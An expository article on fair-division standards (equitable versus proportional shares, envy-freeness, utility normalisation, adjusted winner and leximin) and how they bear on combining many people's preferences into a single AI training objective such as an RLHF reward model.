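# Equal satisfaction or a guaranteed share: combining different people's values into one AI objective

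## The problem and the two standards

One AI system often has to serve people who want different things. A forum may use a single moderation model for all its members, and a chatbot with millions of users answers all of them with the same trained model. Somebody has to decide, openly or by default, how far such a system will go to satisfy each person, group or value system whose wishes count. Each of these is a *party*, and a party's *own measure* is the set of numbers it uses to rate outcomes.

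Mathematicians and economists use two standards that bear on this choice. An *equitable* outcome satisfies every party to the same degree, by each party's own measure. A *fair* outcome, in a technical sense of the word, gives each of n parties at least a proportional share, meaning 1/n of what it would get if everything went its way. Many outcomes meet both standards, but an outcome can be equitable without being fair, as when every party gets nothing.

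### Why one objective for many parties is a division

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a developer can't avoid the question by training the system on values that everybody shares. Such values, like justice or welfare, are too abstract to work as objectives for a system that has to act in particular cases. Once somebody spells them out in enough detail to act on, people disagree again.

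Ordinary training does not avoid the question either. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare pairs of answers and developers fit a *reward model* (a function that gives each answer a single score) to those comparisons. The system then learns to produce answers that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats conflicting comparisons as noisy readings of one right answer. When annotators really do disagree, fitting one score amounts to a vote whose rule is implicit in the statistical method.

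*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show how lopsided the result can be. Two groups of annotators prefer opposite answers, and one group is slightly larger, say 51 people to 49. The basic form of the method then produces a system that always gives the larger group's answer, so the smaller group gets nothing. If two people in the larger group switch sides, the system always gives the opposite answer.

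*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues that this step should follow an explicit rule that people can audit, debate and adjust. To judge such a rule, people need a standard for what it should achieve, and the theory of fair division includes several.

### What there is to divide

Fair division began with *separable goods*, things that one party can have while another goes without. Three children who inherit a sum of money can take a third each, but as the University of St Andrews' *Knaster* points out, they cannot do the same with the family house. Bronisław Knaster, one of the Polish mathematicians who founded the subject, solved this problem with side payments. Suppose the children inherit a car and submit sealed bids of £9,000, £8,100 and £7,200. The highest bidder takes the car and pays two thirds of her bid, £6,000, into a pot. The other two draw a third of their own bids, £2,700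 and £2,400, and all three split the remaining £900 equally. Each child ends up with £300 more than a third of what they think the car is worth.

If money can't be used to compensate the person who gets nothing, a single indivisible item can make the usual fairness criteria impossible to meet. Hsu (2025), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, gives the standard case of one item and two people, where the one left without it will envy the other. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) notes that one good and two people also rule out an equitable division. The two would be equally satisfied only if neither got the good.

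Many of an AI system's decisions cannot be divided among the people they affect. When a moderation model leaves a post up, the post stays up for everyone. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016), in *Fair Public Decision Making*, call such choices public decisions and illustrate them with a couple going out to dinner. Alice likes Italian food and dislikes Indian, Bob has the opposite tastes, and they will eat at the same restaurant. If they are also going to see a film, Bob may accept Italian food in return for choosing the film. Dividing goods is a special case of public decision making in which each decision is about who gets an item, and each alternative pleases only one person.

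A system that faces the same choice repeatedly can also divide its time among the options. Its *policy* is what it does across situations, including the probability or share of time it gives each option. (A language model's policy is a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt.) In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) describe a public broadcaster that splits its airtime between languages, and a club that varies its meeting times to suit members with different free evenings. They regard choosing a single outcome in such settings as unfair on its face, and propose mixing outcomes through a lottery, time shares or a split budget. They have frequent, low-stakes decisions in mind, and acknowledge that for rare, high-stakes decisions the traditional view is that one definite outcome is best and randomising is second best.

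Sometimes a decision can't be shared between people with different values. A developer may have to set one rule for everybody, with no exceptions, on whether a model answers or refuses a certain kind of request. If that rule is fixed and is the only decision being made, people who disagree with it can't get their way on another decision in exchange, or have their preferred rule apply part of the time.

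### Four criteria

The definitions are simplest for separable goods. Sᵢ is the share that party i receives, and uᵢ is party i's own measure of value, scaled so that all the goods together are worth 1 to each party.

| Criterion | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable | Every party's satisfaction, by its own measure, is the same | uᵢ(Sᵢ) = uⱼ(Sⱼ) for all i and j |
| Proportional (fair) | Each of n parties gets at least 1/n of the whole by its own measure | uᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ 1/n for every i |
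| Envy-free | No party would rather have another party's share than its own | uᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Sⱼ) for all i and j |
| Pareto optimal | No change would make some party better off without making another worse off | No division T has uᵢ(Tᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Sᵢ) for every i, with > for at least one |

The two standards can differ even with two people and two pieces of cake. Person 1 gets piece 1, person 2 gets piece 2, and they value the pieces as follows.

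| | Piece 1 | Piece 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Person 2 | 60% | 40% |

Ianovski (2012), in *Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, reads the criteria off tables like this one. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows how much each person values their own piece. Both numbers there are 40%, so the division is equitable, but both are below 50%, so it is not proportional. Each row has a larger number off the diagonal, so each person envies the other. Swapping pieces would give both of them 60%, so the original division was not Pareto optimal either. After the swap, the division is still equitable and neither person envies the other.

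The shortfall can be much larger than ten points. In an example of Ianovski's, the cake is a line from 0 to 1. One person values only the part from 0 to 0.6 but receives the half from 0.5 to 1. The other values only the part from 0.4 to 1 but receives the half from 0 to 0.5. The first person gets just the stretch from 0.5 to 0.6, a sixth of what that person values, and the second also gets a sixth. The division is equitable because these shares are equal, even though swapping the halves would give both people 5/6.

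Equitability compares the value one party places on its share with the value another party places on its own, and it guarantees neither party a minimum. It is the only one of the four criteria that compares values between parties, so it depends heavily on the choice of scale. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019), for example, builds a scale into the definition by dividing the value of each party's share by the value that party places on the whole. Proportionality compares a party's share with the whole, and envy-freeness compares it with the other shares, both using only that party's own values.

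Some of the criteria imply others under extra conditions. *Equitable Division of a Path* (2021) notes that equitable and envy-free divisions are the same when all parties have identical tastes. When tastes differ, a division can meet either criterion without the other. If the parties hand out the whole cake, and the value of a piece is the sum of the values of its parts, an envy-free division is always proportional. If one of n parties valued its own piece at less than 1/n of the cake, it would value the other n − 1 pieces at more than (n − 1)/n in total. It would then value at least one of them at more than 1/n and envy whoever held it. With two parties, a proportional division is also always envy-free. With three, it may not be, since a party can hold exactly a third by its own measure and still think another party got two thirds.

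The requirement to hand out the whole cake is important because, as Ianovski points out, people can get rid of envy by throwing the cake away. Nobody then has anything that anybody else could want. Throwing it away also makes the division equitable, since everyone gets zero, but it cannot make the division proportional.

Proportionality is the oldest of the three fairness criteria. The ancient method of cut-and-choose, in which one child cuts the cake and the other picks a piece, already secures half for each, because the cutter can make two pieces that he or she values equally and the chooser takes whichever looks better. In the early 1940s the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus asked how to extend the method to three people and found a procedure. His colleagues Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster found another that works for any number. Alan Taylor tells this history in the introduction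 to Barbanel's *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division*, and adds that all three men considered participants satisfied if they got at least 1/n of the cake by their own estimate, where n is the number of people. Steinhaus published the model in 1948. Envy-freeness appeared in a book of mathematical puzzles in the late 1950s, according to *Cake Cutting*, a survey article for computer scientists, and the economist Duncan Foley began its formal study in 1967. *Equitable Division of a Path* traces equitability to a 1961 paper by Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier.

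Steinhaus emphasized that under these early methods, a person who follows the instructions gets 1/n even if all the others conspire against him and harm themselves in doing so. Ianovski points out that no method can guarantee an equitable share under those conditions, because whether a person's share is equitable depends on what everyone else gets.

### The proportional share of a shared policy

The criteria need some adjustment when applied to a shared policy, since there are no longer separate shares to compare. Envy-freeness can no longer help anybody choose between policies, because every shared policy trivially satisfies it. Conitzer and colleagues observe that if Alice could change places with Bob at dinner, she would be sitting on the other side of the table with the same food in front of her.

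The other three survive. Let pₖ be the share of time that policy p gives to option k. Party i's satisfaction is then the average of its ratings, weighted by time:

Uᵢ(p) = p₁uᵢ(1) + p₂uᵢ(2) + … + pₖuᵢ(k) + …

A policy p is equitable if every party's satisfaction, Uᵢ(p), is the same. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy raises some party's satisfaction without lowering another's. Because there is no good to divide into n equal shares, Conitzer and colleagues define party i's proportional share as Vᵢ/n, where Vᵢ is the most satisfaction the party could get if it dictated every decision. A policy is proportional if Uᵢ(p) ≥ Vᵢ/n for every party.

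For example, if Alice and Bob disagree about films as well as dinner, and each gets 1 point for a choice they like and 0 for one they dislike, the most either can get over the evening is 2. With two people, the proportional share is half of that, or 1. Italian food followed by Bob's film gives each of them exactly 1.

Without the film, each person's best attainable satisfaction is 1 and their proportional share is 1/2, but whichever restaurant they pick, one of them gets 0. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) uses a case of this form to prove that no method restricted to single fixed outcomes can guarantee proportionality. Such a method cannot guarantee even a small fraction of the share, because one person still gets 0. Conitzer and colleagues propose a weaker standard, under which each party must be able to reach its proportional share by changing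 one decision in its favour. This works for a long list of decisions, but when there is only one, every outcome passes, including the one that leaves Bob with nothing.

Mixing solves the problem. If each of n parties gets an equal turn, during which the system does what that party likes best, party i gets Vᵢ/n from its own turn. As long as it rates no option below zero, the other turns can't reduce its total below that. So a proportional policy always exists if time or probability can be divided. The lottery version is known as random dictator. For a one-time decision, a lottery over restaurants gives Bob his half only in expectation, and he may still end up at one he doesn't like. Dividing time across many decisions comes much closer to actually giving each party its share.

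### Three people, three options

The two standards conflict even in a small example. Three people share an AI system with three options. Two of them rate option A at 1 and everything else at 0. The third rates option B at 1 and everything else at 0. In option C, which all three rate at 0, the system does nothing. The policy sets the share of time the system spends on each option.

Under these ratings, each person's satisfaction is the share of time given to their favourite option. The most anyone can get is 1, so the proportional share is 1/3.

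| Policy | The two who value A | The one who values B | Equitable | Proportional | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 1/2 each | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All C | 0 each | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| All A | 1 each | 0 | No | No | Yes |

A plain majority vote would give all the time to A. This is Pareto optimal, because any time for B would have to come from the two people who value A, but it leaves the third person with nothing. Splitting the time equally between A and B gives everyone 1/2, which is more than the proportional share. Spending all the time on C gives everyone 0.

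Equality alone does not distinguish the policy that gives everyone 1/2 from the policy that gives everyone 0. Any policy that spends as much time on A as on B is equitable, however much time it spends on C, which is doing nothing. A policy of 10% A, 10% B and 80% C therefore also passes. The example is artificial, but option C is realistic, because a language model can nearly always refuse or give an answer too bland to be useful to anyone.

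### The everyday sense of "fair"

In ordinary speech, "fair" covers much more than proportional shares. People call an outcome unfair because somebody deserved better or needed more, or because nobody listened to them. Usage also varies in the literature, where some economists have used "equitable" for envy-free divisions.

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, focus on whether people are heard. They retell a case from the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, in which a court dismissed a woman's traffic ticket, the best result it could give her, but she left angry because the judge had never listened to her evidence. Caiata and colleagues conclude that fairness also requires an equal say in the decision. Their rule for policies gives each of n parties control of 1/n of the time, which must go to that party's favourite option.

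Caiata and colleagues apply the rule to a policy that splits time evenly between A and B, for the same three people but without the option of doing nothing. The person who values B can assign a full third of the time to B. The two who value A should be able to assign two thirds to A between them, but A gets only half. In total, the policy gives the parties 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 of their say. It is equitable, proportional and Pareto optimal, but it still falls short of fairness as Caiata and colleagues understand it, because two people who agree have no more influence on it than one person who disagrees with them.

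## Putting each party's values on a scale

To judge whether a policy is equitable, we first have to decide what the parties' ratings mean. Economists usually treat a party's ratings as a summary of its choices between gambles. Suppose Bob likes Indian food best and Italian food least, and is indifferent between eating Thai food and tossing a coin to choose between Indian and Italian. His rating for Thai food is then halfway between the other two. Ratings of 0 for Italian, ½ for Thai and 1 for Indian fit these preferences, but so do 0, 5 and 10, or 100, 101 and 102.

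If u represents a party's preferences, so does s·u + t, for any positive number s and any number t. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, with different zero points and degree sizes. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, points out that if Alice's number for one outcome is higher than Bob's number for another, nothing in the theory behind the numbers implies that Alice is happier. Comparing differences doesn't help either. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that the ratings alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka.

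A *normalisation* is a rule that fixes the zero and the unit of each party's ratings so that people can compare the numbers.

### What each standard needs

Equitability requires a fixed zero and unit for each party's ratings. If two parties each have a satisfaction of ½, multiplying one party's ratings by 10 or adding 100 to them makes the two unequal, even though neither party's preferences have changed.

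To check whether a party gets a proportional share, we only need to fix the zero point of that party's scale. The condition is Uᵢ(p) ≥ Vᵢ/n, and multiplying party i's ratings by 10 multiplies both sides by 10, so the result doesn't change. Adding a constant can change it. Suppose Bob shares decisions with one other person and gets 0.2 on a scale where his best outcome is 1. He needs at least 0.5, so the condition fails. If he adds 100 to all his ratings, he gets 100.2 out of 101, which is more than half, so the condition holds.

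The Nash product rule, which chooses the outcome with the largest product of the parties' satisfactions, also depends on where each party's scale has its zero, but not on the size of its unit. Multiplying one party's ratings by 10 makes every product ten times as large, so the rule still chooses the same outcome.

| Standard or rule | Effect of multiplying one party's ratings | Effect of adding a constant to them |
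|---|---|---|
| Equitable | Can change the result | Can change the result |
| Proportional share | None | Can change the result |
| Largest product | None | Can change the result |
| Largest sum | Can change the result | None |
| Pareto optimal | None | None |

### A cake worth 10 to one party and 1 to the other

Two parties share a uniform cake, so each of them cares only about the size of its piece. The whole cake is worth 10 to the first party and 1 to the second. If the first party gets a fraction x, equal satisfaction requires

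10x = 1 − x, so x = 1/11.

Both parties then have 10/11 of a unit. The division is Pareto optimal, because any extra cake for one has to come from the other. The first party's proportional share, half the cake, is worth 5 units to it, but it gets less than a fifth of that value. The second party gets almost twice its proportional share.

If both parties value the whole cake at 1 instead, the equation becomes x = 1 − x, and each gets half. The Nash product rule gives each party half on either scale, since 10x(1 − x) and x(1 − x) are both largest at x = ½.

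Aziz (2019) describes the general pattern in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. Rules that prioritise the worst-off party favour whoever has the smallest numbers, while rules that add up satisfaction favour whoever has the largest. Adding up the raw values would give the first party the entire cake. After normalisation, the total is 1 however the parties divide the cake, so the sum no longer favours any division.

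*On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (2024) extends the result beyond this cake. It studies a family of averages that runs from the ordinary sum, through the product, to rules that depend mainly on the worst-off party. For divisible goods and normalised values, the product leads to divisions that are proportional and Pareto optimal, and so does every rule in the family that puts more weight on the worst-off party, but the sum doesn't guarantee proportionality.

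Normalising the parties' values for the cake discards the fact that it was worth 10 to one and 1 to the other. Whether that is a loss depends on what the numbers measured. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019) note in *On the fair division of a random object* that there is no need to normalise if the values are in pounds and the parties can pay each other. The first party can take the whole cake and pay the second £5, which leaves each party £5 better off.

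Without money, we need another basis for comparing people. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) lists four proposals. The first, suggested by the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, is to count the smallest difference a person can notice equally for everyone. The second is to take answers to happiness surveys at face value. Both assume that different people's perceptions are comparable, which is far from obvious. The third is based on what people would choose if they didn't know whose life and tastes they would have, but it requires everyone to reach the same answer. The fourth takes two outcomes for each person, usually their worst and best, and assigns them the same two numbers for everyone.

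The last proposal doesn't require measuring feelings, and its defenders often justify it by fairness rather than psychology. Pivato describes it as legislating that one person's best outcome is morally equivalent to another's. MacAskill and colleagues add that someone could believe one person's preferences are far stronger than everybody else's and still scale them down to stop that person from dominating every decision.

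### Ways to fix the unit

For separable goods, the worst outcome is getting nothing and the best is getting everything, so setting these to 0 and 1 is the same as setting the value of the whole set to 1. The two rules give different scales when parties share their options. Suppose Alice and Bob often eat out together and rate four cuisines.

| | Italian | Indian | Thai | Mexican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
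| Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Thai and Mexican food don't work as compromises, because Alice likes them no better than Indian food and Bob likes them less. The only question left is how to divide the meals between Italian and Indian. The table below keeps each person's least favourite cuisine at 0 and fixes the unit in five different ways, where ū is the person's average rating over the four cuisines.

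| Normalisation | Divide the ratings by | Alice's rating of Italian | Bob's rating of Indian | Italian share of meals at equal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | max u − min u | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| All options add up to 1 | Σ u | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Equal variance | √(average of (u − ū)²) | 2.31 | 2.83 | 55% |
| Best minus average | max u − ū | 1.33 | 2 | 60% |
| Best minus random dictator | max u − U(random dictator) | 2 | 2 | 50% |

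All five splits are equitable on their own scales, but only the 50% split gives both people their proportional share. Scaling up a person's ratings also helps them under one rule and hurts them under another. When each person's ratings add up to 1, Alice's favourite has a higher rating than Bob's, so maximising the sum would mean eating Italian food every time. Equalising satisfaction on the same scale gives Bob two thirds of the meals, because he needs more of them to reach Alice's level of satisfaction.

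Fleurbaey and Zuber trace the worst-to-best scale back at least to 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan and criticised it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposed it for AI systems, on the grounds that giving each person the same maximum and minimum is a fair way to resolve disagreements. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares five methods, and this is the only one that never changes when somebody adds an exact copy of an existing option. If a second, identical Indian restaurant opens, the worst-to-best split stays at 50%, while the split under the rule that all options add up to 1 moves from 33% Italian to 25%.

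Arrow objected that a new best or worst option can change how the old ones compare. If a restaurant opens that Bob likes twice as much as the Indian one, his rating for Indian food falls to ½. Fleurbaey and Zuber also point out that if people always want more income, nobody has a best outcome to set to 1. They instead propose giving everyone's utility curve the same level and slope at the poverty line, so that a little extra income counts equally for everyone there.

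MacAskill and colleagues object that the method ignores everything between the extremes. Their paper is mostly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, which is mathematically the same problem as combining several people's values. In their example, Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids all lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. On a worst-to-best scale, the lie is as bad under the first theory as the ten billion lives of agony are under the second, so Sophie has to tell the truth.

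**Each party's values add up to 1 across all options.** Aziz compares this to giving each voter one vote to spread over the alternatives. The rule is standard for separable goods, and *Competitive Analysis for Online Fair Division under Multiple Fairness Notions* (2026) still analyses the normalised and unnormalised cases separately. When goods arrive one at a time, the person dividing them can also use everyone's known total to work out how much value is still to come. For shared options, though, the rule treats opposite preferences differently. Someone who loves one option and dislikes the rest gets a large number for the favourite, while someone who dislikes one option and loves the rest gets a small number for each option they love. MacAskill and colleagues regard this as a reason to reject the rule.

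MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer scaling each party's ratings to **equal variance**, because they think this gives every party an equal say. Their main argument is geometric. With two options, a party's ratings are the coordinates of a point on a plane. If a party rates both options the same, its point lies on the diagonal and it has no influence on the choice. Distance from the diagonal therefore measures influence, and it is proportional to the standard deviation of the ratings, so equal influence means equal variance. The argument works for any finite number of options, but it depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance means the largest gap on any single option, the same argument leads to the worst-to-best scale.

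Calculating a variance also requires listing the options and deciding how much each one counts. That is manageable for four cuisines, but there is no obvious way to do it for every answer a language model could give. The argument also concerns influence on a sum, where it makes no difference where each party's zero is set. It therefore doesn't settle how to set the zero, which an equitable policy needs.

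**Best minus average or expected outcome.** The gap between a party's best and average outcomes is the most it would give up to learn its own tastes if it otherwise had to choose at random. Stuart Armstrong, in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, finds this intuition appealing but thinks the random choice is ill-defined. It could mean picking random outputs or random outcomes, and either would include options that no party considers sensible. He suggests instead comparing each party's best outcome with what it expects from the random dictator lottery.

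Armstrong acknowledges that his method can count a majority twice. Suppose nine of ten people share one favourite option, the tenth has another, and everyone rates all other options at 0. Random dictator already gives each of the nine 9/10 of what they want, so their gap is 1/10, while the tenth person's gap is 9/10. Dividing by the gap makes each of the nine count nine times as much as the tenth person. Adding up all nine then gives the majority 81 times the tenth person's weight. Equalising satisfaction on the same scale instead favours the tenth person, who gets their favourite option 90% of the time.

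Any of these methods can scale each decision separately or all of them together. Scaling them separately treats every decision as equally important to every party. If Bob barely cares about dinner but cares a lot about films, this ignores that he would happily give up his preferred dinner to get his preferred film. MacAskill and colleagues also prove that separate scaling can lead to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. They prefer a single scale for all decisions, but accept that it is much harder to apply because it requires knowing where each option stands among all those the party might ever face.

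### The choice of zero

The worst-to-best scale puts each party's zero at its worst outcome. Other common choices are the status quo and what happens if the parties fail to agree. Pivato's formula for an outcome worth b to a party is

(b − q) / (M − q),

where q is the party's satisfaction at the status quo and M is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves nobody worse off than the status quo.

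Suppose that 80% of the meals Alice and Bob eat together are currently Italian and the rest are Indian. If they couldn't agree, they would eat separately, which would be worth 0.4 to Alice and 0.1 to Bob on the worst-to-best scale. Let w be the Italian share of their meals together.

| Zero | Alice's satisfaction | Bob's satisfaction | Equal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst cuisine | w | 1 − w | w = 50% |
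| Eating separately | w − 0.4 | 0.9 − w | w = 65% |
| Present habit | w − 0.8 | 0.8 − w | w = 80% |

At 80% Italian, Alice scores 0.8 and Bob scores 0.2 if both measure from their worst cuisine. If they measure from their present habit, both score 0, so a split Bob might complain about counts as equal. At 40% Italian, Alice scores 0 if she measures from eating separately, even though she gets her favourite food at two meals out of five.

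Measuring from the status quo protects whatever advantages people already have, while measuring from the outcome without an agreement rewards people who can do without one or who can make that outcome worse for others. If Alice could reduce the value Bob gets from eating separately to 0, the equal split would move from 65% Italian to 70%.

The choice of zero also determines whether everyone can have a proportional share, which for two people is half of the most each could gain by choosing every meal. If Alice and Bob measure from eating separately, equal turns don't guarantee this share, because Alice would rather eat alone than have Indian food and Bob would rather eat alone than have Italian, so each rates one option below zero. Alice could gain at most 0.6, and getting half of that requires at least 70% of meals to be Italian. Bob could gain at most 0.9, and getting half of that requires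 at most 45% to be Italian, so no split gives both of them a proportional share.

### How recent AI work scales people's values

Much work on AI systems adds up or averages people's ratings, which requires a common unit. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports using a weighted sum but doesn't specify the weights. It favors bargaining rules that select an outcome directly.

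Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, study how to learn the average rating from comparisons by many users. They assume that every user rates one "outside option" at 0, and that random noise of the same size affects everyone's choices. A user who chooses more consistently therefore counts as having a stronger preference. This is close to Edgeworth's idea of counting noticeable differences.

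Even on this scale, standard reward modelling doesn't recover the average. In one of their examples, 70% of users rate an answer at 1 and the other 30% rate it at −M. If M is 3, the average is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the outside option is better on average. The standard method still ranks the answer higher, however large M is, because a comparison records which option a user chose but not how much the user cared. Aouad and colleagues propose a method that fits only which option the majority chose in each pair. In tests with simulated users, it cut disagreement with the average preference from 12% to 8%. The method assumes that ratings are spread symmetrically around their average, which isn't true in the 70–30 example, so it would also rank the answer higher there.

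Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Their 26 respondents, from academic communities, compared pairs of outcomes described by six objectives, such as life years gained and the distance a heart travels. The researchers put each objective on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher always better. They then estimated six weights for each respondent from about 40 comparisons. These weights correctly predicted 76% of answers to further questions.

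Multiplying all of a respondent's weights by the same number leaves their preferences unchanged, so the researchers had to choose a scale for each list before averaging. They treated each list as a vector and scaled it to length 1, so the squares of its weights add up to 1. They mention that making the weights add up to 1 would also work. The choice affects how much each person counts. With vectors of length 1, a respondent who cares about only one objective has a total weight of 1, while one who cares equally about all six has a weight of 1/√6 on each, or about 2.45 in total. If those were the only two respondents, the first would contribute 29% of the combined weight, compared with half if each person's weights added up to 1.

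The study's averaged weights, rescaled to add up to 1, included 0.37 for life years gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for travel distance. Zilberstein and colleagues then trained an allocation policy to maximise the weighted total. In simulations using real patient data from 2019, the current US policy scored 0.308 and the new policy 0.441, while the best allocation possible with perfect foresight scored 0.466. They report the first two scores as 66% and 95% of the best possible, but these percentages depend on which score is treated as zero. Measured from the current policy's score, the new policy achieves 84% of the possible improvement.

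The score measures the average respondent's satisfaction and guarantees nothing to any individual. Under the new policy, hearts travelled 731 miles on average, up from 610, so a respondent who cared mainly about distance would have been worse off. Zilberstein and colleagues note that other ways of combining the weights, including ones designed for fairness, could replace the average.

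## Procedures that equalise satisfaction

Once every party's measure has a zero and a unit, we can calculate how to equalise satisfaction. The problem usually has many solutions, including wasteful ones, so a useful procedure also has to reach a high common level.

### Cutting where two curves cross

In *Better Ways to Cut a Cake*, Brams, Jones and Klamler (2007) compare ways of dividing a cake whose left half is vanilla and right half is chocolate. Person A likes vanilla twice as much as chocolate, and person B likes both equally. Each values the whole cake at 1, so the vanilla half is worth 2/3 to A and 1/2 to B.

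Cut-and-choose favours the chooser here. If A cuts, A's safe cut is 3/8 of the way along, where both pieces are worth the same to A. B takes the right-hand piece, worth 5/8 to B, and A gets 1/2. If B cuts, B's safe cut is in the middle. A takes the vanilla half, worth 2/3 to A, and B gets 1/2.

To equalise their satisfaction, a referee can slide the cut from left to right. A's value for the left piece rises steadily from 0 to 1, and B's value for the right piece falls from 1 to 0, so the two curves must cross. A cut at x in the vanilla half gives A 4x/3 and B 1 − x. These are equal when

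4x/3 = 1 − x, so x = 3/7.

Each person values their own piece at 4/7 of the whole. If they swapped pieces, they would still be equally satisfied, but with only 3/7 each. One of the two arrangements always gives both people at least half, because each person's values for the two pieces add up to 1.

The referee needs to know how much each person values every part of the cake, which gives them a reason to lie. Suppose A reports the true halfway point but claims that nearly all the value lies at the two edges. The cut then moves almost to the middle. By their true values, A gets nearly 2/3 of the cake's value and B gets barely more than half.

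Brams and colleagues propose a *surplus procedure* to discourage this. A first gets everything left of A's halfway point, and B gets everything right of B's. The referee then cuts the strip between them so that each person gets the same proportion of what the strip is worth to them. In the example the cut falls at 7/16, giving A 7/12 and B 9/16, so the result is no longer equitable. Brams and colleagues call this procedure strategy-proof, meaning that no lie is certain to beat honesty whatever the other person values. *Counterexamples in Cake-Cutting* (2008) objects that every procedure that guarantees proportional shares passes this test, because the other person might have the same tastes as the liar. That person would get at least half, leaving the liar no more than the half that honesty guarantees.

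### Adjusted winner

Dividing a cake with a single cut can waste much of its value. Barbanel and Brams (2011), in *Two-Person Cake-Cutting*, give the example of one person who likes the edges and another who likes the centre. Two cuts might give each person what they consider 3/4 of the cake's value. Barbanel and Brams's procedure gives each part of the cake to whoever values it more, then transfers parts from the better-off person until the two are equally satisfied.

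This is a general version of *adjusted winner*, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed to divide several items between two parties. It also works when two parties want opposite things on a list of decisions, because winning a decision is then like receiving an item. Suppose two groups on a forum disagree about four settings of its moderation model, and each group divides 100 points among the settings.

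| Setting | Group 1 | Group 2 | Initial winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 50 | 25 | Group 1 |
| Political posts | 30 | 20 | Group 1 |
| Advertising | 15 | 30 | Group 2 |
| Off-topic posts | 5 | 25 | Group 2 |

Each setting first goes to the group that gave it more points, so group 1 has 80 points and group 2 has 55. Group 1 then gives up part of what it won, starting with the setting on which its points exceed group 2's by the smallest ratio. That is political posts, where each point group 2 gains costs group 1 only 1.5 points, compared with 2 points for profanity. If group 1 gives up a fraction t of that setting, the groups are equal when

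80 − 30t = 55 + 20t, so t = 1/2.

The model therefore follows each group's rule on political posts half the time, and each group gets 65 points. If group 1 had given up part of the profanity setting instead, each group would have ended with about 63.

Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) prove in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that is Pareto optimal and equitable while splitting at most one item. If no two items have the same ratio between the two parties' points, its outcome is the only one that is both Pareto optimal and equitable. Each party also gets at least half of its points, because if both got less than half, both would gain by swapping everything.

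These guarantees apply to the points the parties report. Suppose group 2 learns group 1's points and reports 47, 31, 16 and 6 instead of its real numbers. Group 1 still wins profanity, and group 2 wins the other three settings with a reported 53 points. Group 2 then gives back about 5% of the political setting, and both groups appear to have 51.5 points, but group 2 has 74 by its real numbers.

If both parties lie strategically, there may be no pair of reports where neither party would want to change its own. Aziz and colleagues show that a suitable tie-breaking rule ensures that such a pair exists. The resulting outcome is envy-free and Pareto optimal by the parties' real values, and their total satisfaction is at least three quarters of what honest reports would produce. However, the parties may not be equally satisfied.

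### Any number of parties

Pazner and Schmeidler (1978), in *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations*, propose a standard that works for larger groups. A division is egalitarian-equivalent if there is a single reference bundle that every party likes exactly as much as its own share. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, use a fraction of the whole set as the reference. They scale each party's values so that the whole set is worth 1, then look for a Pareto optimal division in which all parties value their own shares equally. If that common value is 0.65, every party likes its own share exactly as much as 65% of the whole set. With two parties, this gives the same satisfaction as adjusted winner.

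With three parties, such a division may not exist. In an example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues, one party wants only good a and the other two want only good b. Pareto optimality requires giving all of a to the first party, which then has 1. The other two have 1/2 each if they share b equally. Making all three equal would mean throwing away half of a.

The rule therefore uses *leximin* instead, which makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. Here it gives 1, 1/2 and 1/2. To calculate it, we find the highest level that all the parties can reach together. We then fix the level of any party that can't rise further without pushing another below it, and repeat for the rest. For divisible goods or shares of time, each round is a *linear programme*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

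Leximin also guarantees a proportional share in these cases. Splitting every good equally gives each of n parties 1/n, so leximin can't leave the worst-off party with less. Equal turns give the same guarantee for a shared policy if every party rates its worst option 0. For goods, Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that leximin gives every party more than 1/n if an equal split is not Pareto optimal.

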